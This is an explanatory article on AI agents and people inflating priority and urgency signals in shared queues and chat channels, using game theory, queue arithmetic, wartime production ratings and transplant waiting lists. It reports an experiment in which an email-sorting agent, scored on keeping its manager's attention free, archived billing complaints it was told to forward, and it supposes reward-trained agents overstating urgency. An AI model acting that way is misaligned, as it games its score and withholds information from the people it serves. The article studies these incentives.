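# AI agents inflating priority and urgency signals in shared organizational channels

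## What a priority signal does

A priority signal is a mark a sender uses to ask for earlier or closer attention, such as the "high" setting on a support ticket, a page to an engineer's phone at night, or the word "urgent" in a subject line. These signals matter most in a shared channel, which is a queue, inbox, chat room or pager that several senders use to reach the same receivers. AI agents now send them alongside people. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and sends messages to pursue a multi-step task for a person or organization, called its principal. An agent can gain by marking its own task as more pressing than it is. If many senders do this, priority levels rise without a matching rise in the importance of the tasks. This is signal inflation, and it leaves receivers unable to tell from the signals what to handle first.

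Receivers need priority signals because they cannot read everything at once. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention" and so a need to allocate it (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien, *Attention and Organizations*). Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a handbook chapter on alerting, gives the rule of thumb that a person can react to a pager with real urgency only a few times a day before tiring. AI agents have a similar limit when they receive messages. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) models each agent as having a queue of waiting messages and a limited context, the text it can hold at one time. If every message goes straight into the context, the oldest drop out as it fills, perhaps before the agent makes a decision that depends on them.

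The University of Alaska Anchorage's *Enterprise Service Management Priority Matrix*, a guide for staff who handle service requests, rejects working in order of arrival as simplistic. It adds that overloaded teams without an agreed order tend to "cherry pick" the tickets they like while urgent ones wait.

Handling requests in order of arrival also ignores what senders know. Micro Focus's help pages give the example of a fault in accounting software that may be serious but harmless until the end of the financial year. The accounts department knows that date, but the help desk may not. In the help-desk program GLPI, according to its *Matrix of calculus for priority*, the user states how urgent the matter is, a technician usually sets how large its effect is, and the program computes a priority from the two. One of the two inputs therefore comes from the party that wants the work done, which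 makes the signal informative but also open to exaggeration.

### Forms of signal

The mildest priority signals wait in a queue until someone looks at them, such as the priority level assigned to a request or the severity level assigned to a fault or outage. Many queues also have an escalation label, which moves a matter to people with more expertise or authority. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* distinguishes functional escalation, a transfer to a more expert technical team, from hierarchical escalation, which brings in management because an incident is serious or is taking too long.

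Other priority signals interrupt the people who receive them. Google sorts the alerts that its monitoring systems send to people into tickets, email alerts and pages. It describes a page as a heavy demand on an employee's time because it interrupts work, an evening or sleep. *Notify a channel or workspace*, a help article from the chat program Slack, explains that "@channel" notifies every member of a channel and "@here" notifies only those who are active. In channels of six or more members, Slack asks the sender to confirm, and in enterprise channels of 10,000 or more, only owners and administrators can use either mention. The same article has instructions for apps whose bots notify members.

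An agent can signal urgency without any special feature by writing "Blocking the launch, please look now" in any text box, and no administrator can restrict such wording. A confidence score can also signal priority, though less obviously. Some systems route work by a model's stated probability that its own answer is right, and send low-scoring cases to a human reviewer. In those systems, reporting 40% instead of 90% is as much a request for attention as writing "urgent".

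### Severity, urgency and priority

In ordinary speech these words overlap. Support teams separate them, and the separation shows where inflation gets in.

Severity is the size of an effect. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* uses it for the scope of a bug's effect on the Firefox browser, so crashes with data loss are S1, the top level, and visual flaws around circular images are S3. IT support teams often call this "impact" instead. UNC's *ServiceNow Dictionary* defines urgency as how long it will be until a problem significantly affects the business. Priority is a problem's place in the order of work, based on its severity and urgency. ITIL (2011), a framework for managing IT services, derives priority from impact and urgency and attaches deadlines to it. For example, a service agreement might require staff to resolve "Priority 2" incidents within 12 hours. In Mozilla's *Priority Definitions*,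 the levels are purely a schedule. P1 means a fix in the current release cycle, P3 means the backlog, and P5 means Mozilla will not fix the bug but will accept a patch. Mozilla reserves P4 for automated test bots.

Severity and urgency are claims that someone can later check, while priority is a decision, which can be unwise but not false. Problems start when the sender of a request sets the priority directly. In the issue tracker that Google documents for developers, every new issue must have a priority from P0 to P4, with P2 as the default. The description of P0 combines a claim (a full outage, or a critical function down for everyone, with no known workaround) with a demand (immediate action with as many resources as it takes). Changing the priority later counts as a "major" edit and sends email to everyone who has asked for such updates, so people can interrupt others by raising the priority.

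In an example from the University of Alaska Anchorage, a customer files a "high priority" request for a high-performance laser mouse, although the old one works and the job is mostly word processing. The support team will probably give the request a lower priority. The university's remedy for such disagreements is a written policy that defines each level and gives examples. Its guide also counts a request from a VIP as more urgent, so even on a carefully kept scale, a priority level can reflect the requester's status as well as the need.

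### How an AI agent comes to send them

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a typical workplace agent. When someone in a Slack channel tags it with a request, it splits the task into stages, works through them with the tools that administrators have connected, and posts the result in a thread. It can schedule work for itself over hours or days. With "ambient" behavior switched on, it also flags information it judges that people need and follows up on threads that have gone quiet, so it draws people's attention without being told to. Two months later, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reported on a Slack product that places coding agents from several companies in channels where whole teams can watch and steer them.

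An agent's underlying model receives text about what has just happened and responds with a tool call. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as coworkers, the instructions let the agent reply to an item, post in a chat space, start a new email, or do nothing and record why. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), one assistant serves a whole team. It can post in any channel, mention people, or message them privately, and it calls a "wait" function when nothing needs it. The agent therefore decides at every turn whether to send a message. If a tool includes a priority field, the agent fills it in as part of the same call, and "P0" takes no more effort than "P3".

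The person who receives a message may not know that a machine chose its priority level. The agent in *Trilemma* (2026) works for one employee and posts from that employee's Slack account, so colleagues see its messages under a familiar name. (Its instructions forbid it to post on its own initiative.) When such an agent marks a message "urgent", the label carries the credibility the employee has built up.

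*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of this in a real workplace. It examined an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used in their chats, documents and bug trackers. Over five months, the agent produced more than 11,000 responses. It filed bugs unprompted from chat discussions, sent direct messages, and could reorder the priorities of bugs. The researchers interviewed 17 users about working with the agent, but did not set out to score its priority choices. No one appears to have measured yet how accurately agents set priority flags in the field, so the argument has to start from arithmetic.

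### Precision and capacity

Suppose a team receives 100 requests a day. Five are urgent, and the team can handle 20 promptly. It handles flagged requests first, in random order because all flags look the same. Senders flag all five urgent requests and a varying number of the other 95. The precision of a flag is the share of flagged requests that are truly urgent.

| Share of non-urgent requests flagged | Flagged items (average) | Precision | Urgent requests handled promptly |
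|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 14.5 | about 34% | 100% |
| About 16% | 20 | 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 52.5 | about 10% | about 38% |
| All | 100 | 5% | 20% |

At 10%, about two flags in three are wrong, but no urgent request waits because the team has time for everything flagged. Once flagged items outnumber the 20 places, the places are assigned among them at random, and some urgent requests miss out. When senders flag everything, an urgent request has a 20% chance of getting a place, the same as if nobody flagged anything.

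The results in the table depend on the number of urgent requests (U), the number of flagged items (F), and the team's capacity (C). Precision is U/F. The share of urgent requests handled promptly is C/F, or 100% if F is no larger than C. This share therefore equals precision multiplied by C/U, up to 100%. Here C/U is 4, so precision can fall to 25% before any urgent request is delayed. A team with capacity for only 10 would already miss about three in ten urgent requests at the 10% rate of false flags.

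Even below the threshold, false flags delay other work, and if the flag is a page, each one interrupts somebody. The calculation also assumes that receivers keep treating every flag alike, but people who meet many false alarms start to discount the next one. For both reasons, inflation does more harm than the table suggests.

Emergency medicine has a close parallel. After a mass-casualty incident, staff label patients critical or noncritical, and "overtriage" is the share of patients labeled critical who are actually noncritical (100% minus precision). Earlier analyses had found that deaths among critical patients rise linearly with overtriage. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), by Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, simulated patients competing for staffed trauma bays and operating rooms, with the risk of death growing over time. More overtriage could go with more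 deaths, fewer deaths or a mixed result, depending on its cause. In every scenario, the ratio of critical patients to treatment capability mattered more than overtriage.

The 100-request team shows how that can happen. On a bad day, 15 requests are urgent, and senders still flag 10% of the rest. Precision rises to about 64%, far better than on a normal day, but only about 85% of urgent requests are handled promptly. Precision alone is therefore a poor measure of whether the signals are working; the number of flagged items must also be compared with the team's capacity. The medical result is a simulation and an analogy, but it is a reason not to blame inflation too quickly. If 30 requests are urgent and the team can handle 20, ten will wait even when every flag is accurate.

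### Three problems that look alike

Three different faults produce the same overflowing queue, so the right remedy depends heavily on the cause, even if the cause hardly matters to the person with the queue.

Higher volume alone can delay urgent requests, even if nobody exaggerates more than before. If the team's requests double to 200, with 10 urgent and the same 10% of the others flagged, about 34% of flagged requests are still urgent, but only about 69% of urgent requests get prompt handling. Agents can easily add volume. The one that Qadri and colleagues studied turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and a participant complained that it spammed chat threads until the team lost focus. Another participant described the opposite problem, a bystander effect in which colleagues saw that the agent had responded to a call for help, assumed that someone was dealing with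 it, and stayed silent.

A sender can also set a priority level too high by mistake. The agent tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it mistook the executive for a front-line responder. It also flagged differences between versions of documents as errors, and developers arrived one morning to a pile of notifications. Nothing suggests that the agent gained by any of this. Much simpler alerting systems make the same kind of mistake. Google recounts that Bigtable, one of its internal services, once had a performance target based on an average that the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. The system emailed engineers as the service neared the limit and paged them when it crossed it. It sent so many alerts that engineers spent much of their time looking for the few that required action, and they often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily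 loosened the target and switched off the email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. Better thresholds were enough in that case because no sender had a reason to work around them.

The remaining fault is a priority level that the sender sets for its own advantage. Signal inflation, as used here, covers both mistakes and levels set for advantage, but a self-interested sender adapts to a new threshold, unlike a faulty alarm. Scoring can give an agent a reason to set levels this way. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested an agent that sorted email for a product manager. Its instructions told it to forward messages from customers and to flag anything time-sensitive or financially significant. They also told it that its performance score was the share of the manager's attention spent on core work, and that messages about billing complaints would count against that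 score. The agent archived all four of the billing complaint messages that it should have forwarded to the manager or flagged as urgent.

That distortion was downward because the score rewarded quiet. An agent scored on how quickly other people dealt with its requests would instead have a reason to raise their priority, though the email test did not try this. In a single case, it can be hard to tell whether a sender chose the wrong level by mistake or for advantage. Over many cases, this can be tested by keeping the requests the same and changing what the sender stands to gain. Levels set by mistake should stay roughly the same, while levels set for advantage should change with the reward.

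## Why senders overstate urgency

The team in the earlier example receives 100 requests a day, five of them urgent, and can handle 20 promptly. If senders flag only the five urgent requests, 15 places remain for the other 95, so each routine request has about a 16% chance of prompt handling. Flagging one of them as urgent raises its chance to 100%. The other 94 routine requests each lose less than one percentage point and no urgent request waits, so the first sender to exaggerate can reasonably think that it does no harm.

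Senders still benefit from exaggerating urgency as the practice spreads. When they flag half of the routine requests as urgent, a flagged request has about a 38% chance of getting prompt attention and an unflagged one has none. When they flag everything, the chance is 20%, and it drops to zero for anyone who stops flagging. As long as flagging carries no penalty, a sender does better by flagging, whatever the others do.

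Flags add no capacity, however, so any place one sender gains is lost by another. Suppose prompt handling is worth 10 points for an urgent request and 1 point for a routine one. With honest flags, the 20 places produce 65 points a day, from five urgent requests and 15 routine ones. When senders flag everything, the team picks at random, reaches one urgent request on an average day, and produces 29 points. Senders whose requests are sometimes urgent and sometimes routine all lose in the long run, but none of them can prevent it by holding back alone. Each sender gets the whole benefit of moving up the queue, while the delay is spread across everyone. Economists call this a commons problem, after the shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze.

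Trust is also a shared resource. Receivers who do not track which sender raised which false alarm come to discount honest senders as heavily as the rest. If a receiver keeps a separate record for each sender, a false alarm reduces trust only in the sender that raised it.

In practice, receivers know that senders exaggerate and allow for it, and senders know this. The analysis so far has left this out by treating receivers as passive. Game theorists have worked out how much information still gets through when both sides adjust in this way.

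### How much free labels can convey

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot check on arrival. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the simplest version, a request has a true urgency u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender knows u and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a level of response a and wants it to match u. The sender wants it to match u + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the squared difference between a and the response that side wants.

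Senders cannot keep reporting exact, honest numbers in this model. If receivers believed reports exactly as stated, a sender with a bias of 0.05 and a request whose true urgency is 0.40 would report 0.45. Once receivers learned to subtract 0.05, the same sender would report 0.50.

Coarse labels are more stable because a sender can exaggerate only by jumping a whole label. A sender exactly at the cut-off between two labels must find the two responses equally good, so this sender's ideal response, b above the cut-off, must be halfway between them. Each response is the midpoint of the range that its label covers. Together these conditions make each range 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N labels can carry information only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

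With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three labels and 1.2 for four, so at most three survive.

| Label | True urgency | Share of cases | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 13% | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 33% | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 53% | 0.73 |

A bias of one-twentieth of the scale is enough to put more than half of all cases under the top label. The labels are still useful because they remove about 81% of the receiver's uncertainty, measured as variance. The receiver responds to a "high" request with 0.73, which is right on average, so the sender does not fool it. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that the sender's expected loss in this version equals the receiver's plus the squared bias, b². Vague labels therefore hurt both sides, and the sender would also prefer more precise labels if it could commit to using them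 honestly.

The number of usable labels falls quickly as bias grows. It is seven at b = 0.01 and two at b = 0.12. At 0.25 or more, no label carries information. Even with a small bias, the labels can fail completely. If receivers ignore them, senders have no reason to choose them with care, and if senders choose carelessly, receivers are right to ignore them. The formula thus gives the most that free labels can convey, with no guarantee that a team will get there. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

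Crawford and Sobel describe only the equilibrium, but a simple calculation shows one way to reach it. Suppose a manager defines three labels that each cover a third of cases, and senders and receivers then adjust in turn, with b still 0.05. Senders just below each cut-off switch to the next label up because it suits them better, so the top label, "high", grows to 38% of cases. Receivers notice that "high" now includes milder requests and respond to it less strongly. That makes the label a better fit for slightly less urgent requests, and its share grows to 42%, then 45%, and eventually 53%, without anyone telling a large lie.

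### When every sender wants to be first

The sender in that model exaggerates only up to a point. Someone with a trivial problem wants slightly more attention than it warrants, but does not want an engineer woken for it. Many senders have no such limit and want to be helped first, however urgent their problem really is.

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders of this kind. It starts from the principle that every message in use must be worth the same to the sender, who would otherwise always choose the best one. With a single proposal to accept or reject, the sender does no better by communicating than by staying silent. In a queue where each sender has one request, flagged and unflagged requests must therefore have the same chance of prompt handling, so the flag has no effect.

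With more than two possible outcomes, a favored message can still carry some information, but exaggeration makes it less informative. In the paper's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good. Each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank values passing the first reform at 1 and the second at 2, regardless of which is good. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure it is good. In the stable arrangement, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is bad. That recommendation is right exactly 75% of the time, and the lawmaker follows it half the time. The lawmaker always follows a recommendation of the first reform, so either recommendation gives the think tank an average value of 1. A top priority label could become less persuasive in the same way, until using it gains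 a sender no more than using the label below.

Senders can also be honest about matters in which they have no stake. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which product sells, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a department with ten open tickets may be credible about which of them matters most, even if nobody believes its claims about how they compare with other departments' tickets.

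That kind of honesty is fragile because the seller tells the truth only when lying would gain nothing. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) shows that communication generally breaks down once the sender has private preferences unrelated to the truth. For instance, a department might quietly favor the ticket its manager keeps asking about, and its ranking would then reflect the manager's interest. A slight concern for the truth can help, but *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that only some informative arrangements survive when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts.

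### When exaggeration has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds to the Crawford–Sobel model a cost to the sender that rises with the size of the lie. This cost can come from random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. In the worked example, it equals k times the square of the gap between the claimed and true levels, so k = 0 is cheap talk.

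Nearly every sender still exaggerates, and receivers discount the claims accordingly, so honesty works against the sender. If receivers expect everyone to add 0.2, they will treat a truthful report of 0.5 as a 0.3. Senders therefore keep exaggerating, even though they are penalized for it and deceive nobody. For low and middling cases, receivers can work out the exact truth by discounting, which is never possible when labels carry no penalty.

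Discounting exaggerated claims fails near the top of the scale. If the highest claim is 1, a sender whose true urgency is 0.95 and who needs to overstate it by 0.2 cannot do so. In Kartik's phrase, senders "run out" of claims, so the most urgent cases bunch at the maximum. When telling the truth carries the smallest penalty for every sender, some bunching remains however large the penalty for lying is.

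In Kartik's formulas, senders exaggerate less as the penalty for lying grows. Suppose the bias is still 0.05 and k is 0.25, so that a lie hurts the sender a quarter as much as an equally large error in the response. A sender whose true level is 0.50 then claims about 0.69, and the top 20% of cases all claim the maximum. With k = 1, the same sender claims about 0.55, and only about the top 7% claim the maximum. When labels carried no penalty, 53% of cases shared the top label.

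The model also explains why inflation shows up in the words themselves. When lying has no direct downside for the sender, a label means whatever receivers have learned to expect from it, and a team could do as well with "blue" and "green" as with "urgent" and "routine". A downside to lying ties labels to their literal meaning. Kartik shows that credulous receivers, who take claims at face value, have a similar effect. Software that pages an engineer for every P0 is a credulous receiver because it cannot discount the label.

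### Why a higher level helps only for a while

When the top level is crowded, the obvious response is to add another above it, as wartime production agencies did with their priority ratings. The theory gives this some support. Kartik notes that on a scale with no upper end, even a tiny penalty for lying lets receivers work out every sender's true level, because senders can always claim a higher one.

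If senders face no penalty for choosing a higher label, though, the number of labels that can be informative depends on the senders' bias, and a manager cannot raise that number by adding a label. Suppose a manager adds a "critical" level to the three labels in the table, meant for the most urgent 10% of cases. It works well at first. If senders and receivers then adjust in turn as before, "critical" covers 23% of cases after one round, 31% after two and 35% after three. The labels below it shift to less urgent cases, and after about a dozen rounds nobody uses "low". The team is back to three working labels, and the share of cases given the top one is rising back toward 53%.

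Adding a higher priority level can give lasting relief when exaggeration is penalized and the new level is above the true urgency of any possible case. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.25, no sender needs to add more than 0.2, so a scale that ran to 1.2 would leave room for everyone's exaggeration. But organizations usually define a new level for real emergencies, so the most urgent cases belong there even when reported honestly, and their senders have no higher level to exaggerate to.

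### What keeps signals informative

People are often more honest than these models predict. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several laboratory experiments in which human senders revealed more information than theory predicts. It also cites experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight or discounted them too strongly. Real receivers may therefore discount messages more or less than Kartik's model predicts.

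Repeated dealings can keep senders honest because a receiver who remembers past false alarms can ignore the sender next time, although this hurts the receiver too if the next alarm is real. Lipnowski and Ravid cite a result by Best and Quigley on the limits of reputation for a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-term receivers. Such a sender can credibly sort cases into groups, however small, and name the group that a case belongs to, but cannot credibly promise to exaggerate only a set share of the time.

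Reputation is a weaker check on overstated urgency when the sender is an AI agent. It restrains a sender only if the sender's record follows it and the loss of trust affects its choices. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has no reason to protect its reputation unless its training or instructions give it one, and a model update can change its habits while its name stays the same. If it posts from an employee's account, like the agent in *Trilemma*, the employee bears the loss of trust. Repeated dealings may therefore restrain the agent's principal, who can correct it or switch it off, more than the agent itself.

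Wolitzky shows that full honesty is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, and that when their goals differ, a smaller difference allows more distinct labels to be credible. An AI assistant that serves a whole team should therefore have less reason to exaggerate to that team than one that serves a single employee, provided that it actually pursues the interests of those it serves.

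Clear gaps between categories also help keep senders honest. Suppose urgency can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A sender with a bias of up to 0.125 will report it truthfully, because claiming the next level up would overshoot the sender's preferred response by at least as much as the truth falls short of it. At a bias of 0.1875, the example Wolitzky uses, a sender at 0 gains by claiming 0.25. "Nobody can log in" and "one person's screen is slow" are far enough apart to discourage small exaggerations, whereas "high" and "medium" have no clear gap between them.

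*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the sender's position in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model saw the true value, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The models reported the true value exactly when they had no bias, and the true value plus the bias when they had one. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructions that stressed honesty produced almost the same results as instructions to maximize the model's own payoff.

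The models' messages were inflated but still very informative. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the models averaged 0.96 at the smallest bias and 0.82 at the largest, excluding one model that often broke the required format. The most informative arrangement in the theory gives only 0.53 and 0.18. The exaggeration gained the sender nothing because the receiver, a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, could subtract the bias.

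Overstated urgency is harder to correct in a shared channel, where agents may overstate by different amounts. If some agents report urgency accurately and others add 0.12, a report of 0.60 could mean 0.60 or 0.48, and a receiver who cannot tell the agents apart cannot correct it. On a scale with a fixed maximum, adding a constant would also give the most urgent cases the same score.

The result also doesn't show that the models would stay this transparent when vagueness would benefit them. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many labels the theory allows, GPT-5.5 stated a correct range in 65% to 80% of its messages and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% to 99%. Using the coarse labels usually left the sender worse off, because the receiver had already learned to read its exact reports, so the models had little to gain from strategic vagueness. None of them had trained in the game.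 The paper also cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which senders learned the same game through trial and error for reward. Those senders' messages tended to become less informative as their bias grew. An agent trained to get its own requests handled quickly might behave more like those senders than like the eight models.

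## Priority inflation in human institutions

Some institutions kept detailed enough records of how people set priority levels for one another to compare with the theory. In each case, it is hard to tell exaggeration from honest caution or a real rise in need.

### War production ratings

In the summer of 1940, the US government began assigning priority ratings to special military orders. A factory with several orders for the same valve or steel plate had to fill the higher-rated ones first. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history *The United States at War* (1946), describes how the scale grew. The first ratings were A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. When A orders began to compete with each other in some factories, officials introduced finer ratings such as A-1-a, and eventually AA and AAA.

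Crowding in the A-1 priority rating began before the United States entered the war. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), officials split A-1 into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j, in November 1941, a month before the attack on Pearl Harbor. By spring 1942, the whole priority system had broken down.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give two reasons why so many orders received the top rating, A-1. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one ran late. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they too tended to choose A-1. A contractor with an A rating could extend it to any material it judged necessary for the job. Firms could therefore issue top ratings for requests that no official had examined.

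In the first six months of 1942, the military and other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the entire American economy had ever produced in a year. Manufacturers that needed a rating to get materials applied to Washington, and in June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications arrived in a week. A committee divided the expected supply of each scarce material among the agencies every quarter, but the officials who issued ratings exceeded these limits, and ratings did not expire. Firms ended up with rights to more material than existed, and a rating became what both histories call a "hunting license."

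*Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, reports that scores, possibly hundreds, of production lines closed briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 when materials stopped arriving. Ratings also stopped putting orders in a useful sequence. A manufacturer with more AA-1 orders for components than it could fill had to take them in the order they arrived. The Navy might get electrical equipment for ships that would not launch for another year while the Army waited for parts it needed at once. This is close to the last row of the table in the first section, where senders flag everything and the flag stops having any effect.

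A rating could also understate a project's urgency. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the Manhattan Project's records, explains that senior officials knew from the outset how urgent the atomic bomb was but kept the project's rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. They relied on special arrangements to compensate. The project did not receive an AA-1 rating until July 1944.

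Some of the rise in ratings reflected real need, since the country had just entered a world war. Staff at the War Production Board, the civilian agency that ran war production from January 1942, separated need from exaggeration by comparing the date by which a supply officer demanded an item with the date when anyone could use it. Many officers were trying to finish products in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years before shipment. Some shipyards held steel they could not install for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

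The official history describes this habit of asking for too much, too early, as almost universal from February 1942 onward, except in foreign orders. It attributes the habit to officers' excessive loyalty to their own programs and does not suggest that they profited personally. Some agencies also inflated their orders partly to push industry to expand, a purpose they may have thought legitimate. These judgments need some caution because the reviewers worked for an agency in open dispute with the armed services. The history also relies on examples and does not count how many ratings were too high.

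### From ratings to rations

The War Production Board first tried to repair the system with the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory in June 1942. Each manufacturer reported its orders, their ratings and its stocks of materials, and the Board decided how much material the manufacturer could buy. Prime contractors could no longer rate raw materials. But the Board had too few staff to process the reports, and parts of the Board opposed the plan.

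In November 1942 the Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminum. Seven agencies, including the Army, the Navy and the office for civilian supplies, first estimated how much of each metal they needed. A committee compared the totals with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed monthly amount. Each agency divided its share among its contractors, who divided theirs among subcontractors. Every allotment carried a number, and mills delivered metal only for orders with such a number. Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

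Under the old system, officials could give one contractor a top rating without taking anything from their other contractors. Under the new one, steel for one contractor left less for the rest. So the agencies had to choose among their own projects, which they knew far more about than the Board did.

The agencies still exaggerated, but they now overstated quantities because they expected the committee to cut whatever they asked for. In one quarter they requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, still about 10% more than it expected the mills to produce. Components such as valves and motors stayed under the old ratings, and AA-1 orders for them kept piling up. The Board was already scheduling the production of some scarce components, such as machine tools. In 1943 it extended this control to more components and could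 freeze a schedule so that new ratings couldn't disrupt it.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree with the many historians who credit the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing war production, mainly because of the plan's timing. It became compulsory in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked the month before, and aluminum production peaked in October, as orders fell. In the third quarter, the agencies passed on to contractors only 93.2% of the carbon steel they received, which suggests that steel was no longer desperately short.

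The ratings scale also eventually stabilized, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute to plentiful raw materials. The wartime record is therefore good evidence that ratings that can be issued freely inflate when supplies are scarce, but much weaker evidence that rationing stopped the inflation, because the shortage was ending at the same time.

### Intensive care and the liver waiting list

Organ transplants allow a more precise test because hospitals record measurements of how sick each patient is, as well as the patient's place on the waiting list. Until March 1, 2002, the US system for allocating livers put patients in intensive care ahead of all others, and doctors decided whom to admit to intensive care. After that date, priority depended on the MELD score, which combines three blood measurements to predict how likely a patient is to die without a transplant. *Gaming the Liver Transplant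 Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared about 5,200 transplants in the year before the change with about 5,400 in the year after.

The share of liver recipients who came from an ICU fell from 24.4% to 13.4%. Over the same period, recipients' average MELD score rose from 18.3 to 20.0, so they were, if anything, sicker. But some of the fall in ICU recipients would have happened without any gaming, because once being in an ICU no longer moved patients to the front of the waiting list, fewer livers would go to ICU patients even if doctors admitted the same people.

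Differences between areas are more revealing. Of the country's 50 local areas for sharing livers, 23 had only one transplant center. In the other 27, a center could win a liver from a rival's patient by moving its own patient into intensive care.

| | Areas with one center | Areas with several centers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who came from an ICU, before the change | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Recipients who came from an ICU, after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
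| Average MELD score of ICU recipients, before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average MELD score of ICU recipients, after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

Before the change, centers with local rivals drew about twice as large a share of their recipients from intensive care as other centers did, and those recipients were healthier by the blood measurements. Afterward, most of the difference in share and all of the difference in health disappeared. If patients had been sicker in areas with several centers, the intensive-care recipients there would not have been healthier. Honest caution is also a poor explanation, because the new ranking rule gave doctors no reason to change a sincere opinion that a patient needed intensive care. The reform came close to the test proposed earlier, which keeps the cases the same and changes what the sender stands to gain.

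Snyder does not claim to have proved that competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centers may differ from other areas in ways the data do not capture. The results on ICU use hold under every set of statistical controls, but those on the health of ICU patients lose significance under some.

Snyder also used the reform to check whether the gaming had sent livers to the wrong patients, and found no sign that it had. If centers with rivals had been pushing healthy patients ahead of sick ones, the average recipient in their areas should have become noticeably sicker after the reform than recipients elsewhere, but this did not happen. Snyder's explanation is that each center moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the exaggerations offset one another and the order of patients barely changed. The old rules may have helped, because they ranked patients within the ICU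 group by clinical scores, which still separated patients after that group had become crowded.

The gaming burdened patients and hospitals with unnecessary intensive care. The best-known allegations concern the University of Illinois, in the highly competitive Chicago market. According to newspaper reports that Snyder cites, some of its supposed ICU patients spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when news came that a suitable liver was available. The university eventually paid a $2 million fine.

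### Treatment as a signal on the heart waiting list

Heart transplants followed a similar pattern at first. *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2004) found that transplant centers facing more competition listed more patients in the most severe category. After a 1999 reform clarified the criteria, the link was no longer statistically significant. Snyder points out that these aggregate data could not show whether any heart had gone to a different patient as a result.

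Until October 2018, the system for allocating donor hearts to adults had three broad levels of urgency, and most candidates were in the highest, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*. The system's designers had expected few patients at that level. A patient's level depended on the treatment doctors had chosen, on the assumption that patients nearer death need more treatment. Research by Parker and colleagues, reported in Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*, suggested that some centers overtreated patients to improve their chances of getting a heart.

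KENW (2016), a radio station, described the dilemma of a doctor who wants to help a patient get a heart and must decide whether to step up treatment beyond what seems necessary, just to move the patient up the waiting list. The extra treatment can injure the patient. Clinicians quoted in *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016) say their colleagues generally agree that therapies that raise priority are overused. One of these therapies was a catheter left in the artery to the lungs. Damage to blood vessels from such catheters had become a major justification for requesting the top priority level by special exception, so an injury from a treatment that raised priority could become grounds for a new urgent request.

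The 2018 reform replaced the three levels with six. It lowered the priority of stable patients with implanted heart pumps and raised the priority of patients on two temporary devices, balloon pumps and ECMO. A balloon pump inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, and an ECMO machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. To qualify for the highest levels, most patients also needed measurements showing that their heart could not supply the body with enough blood.

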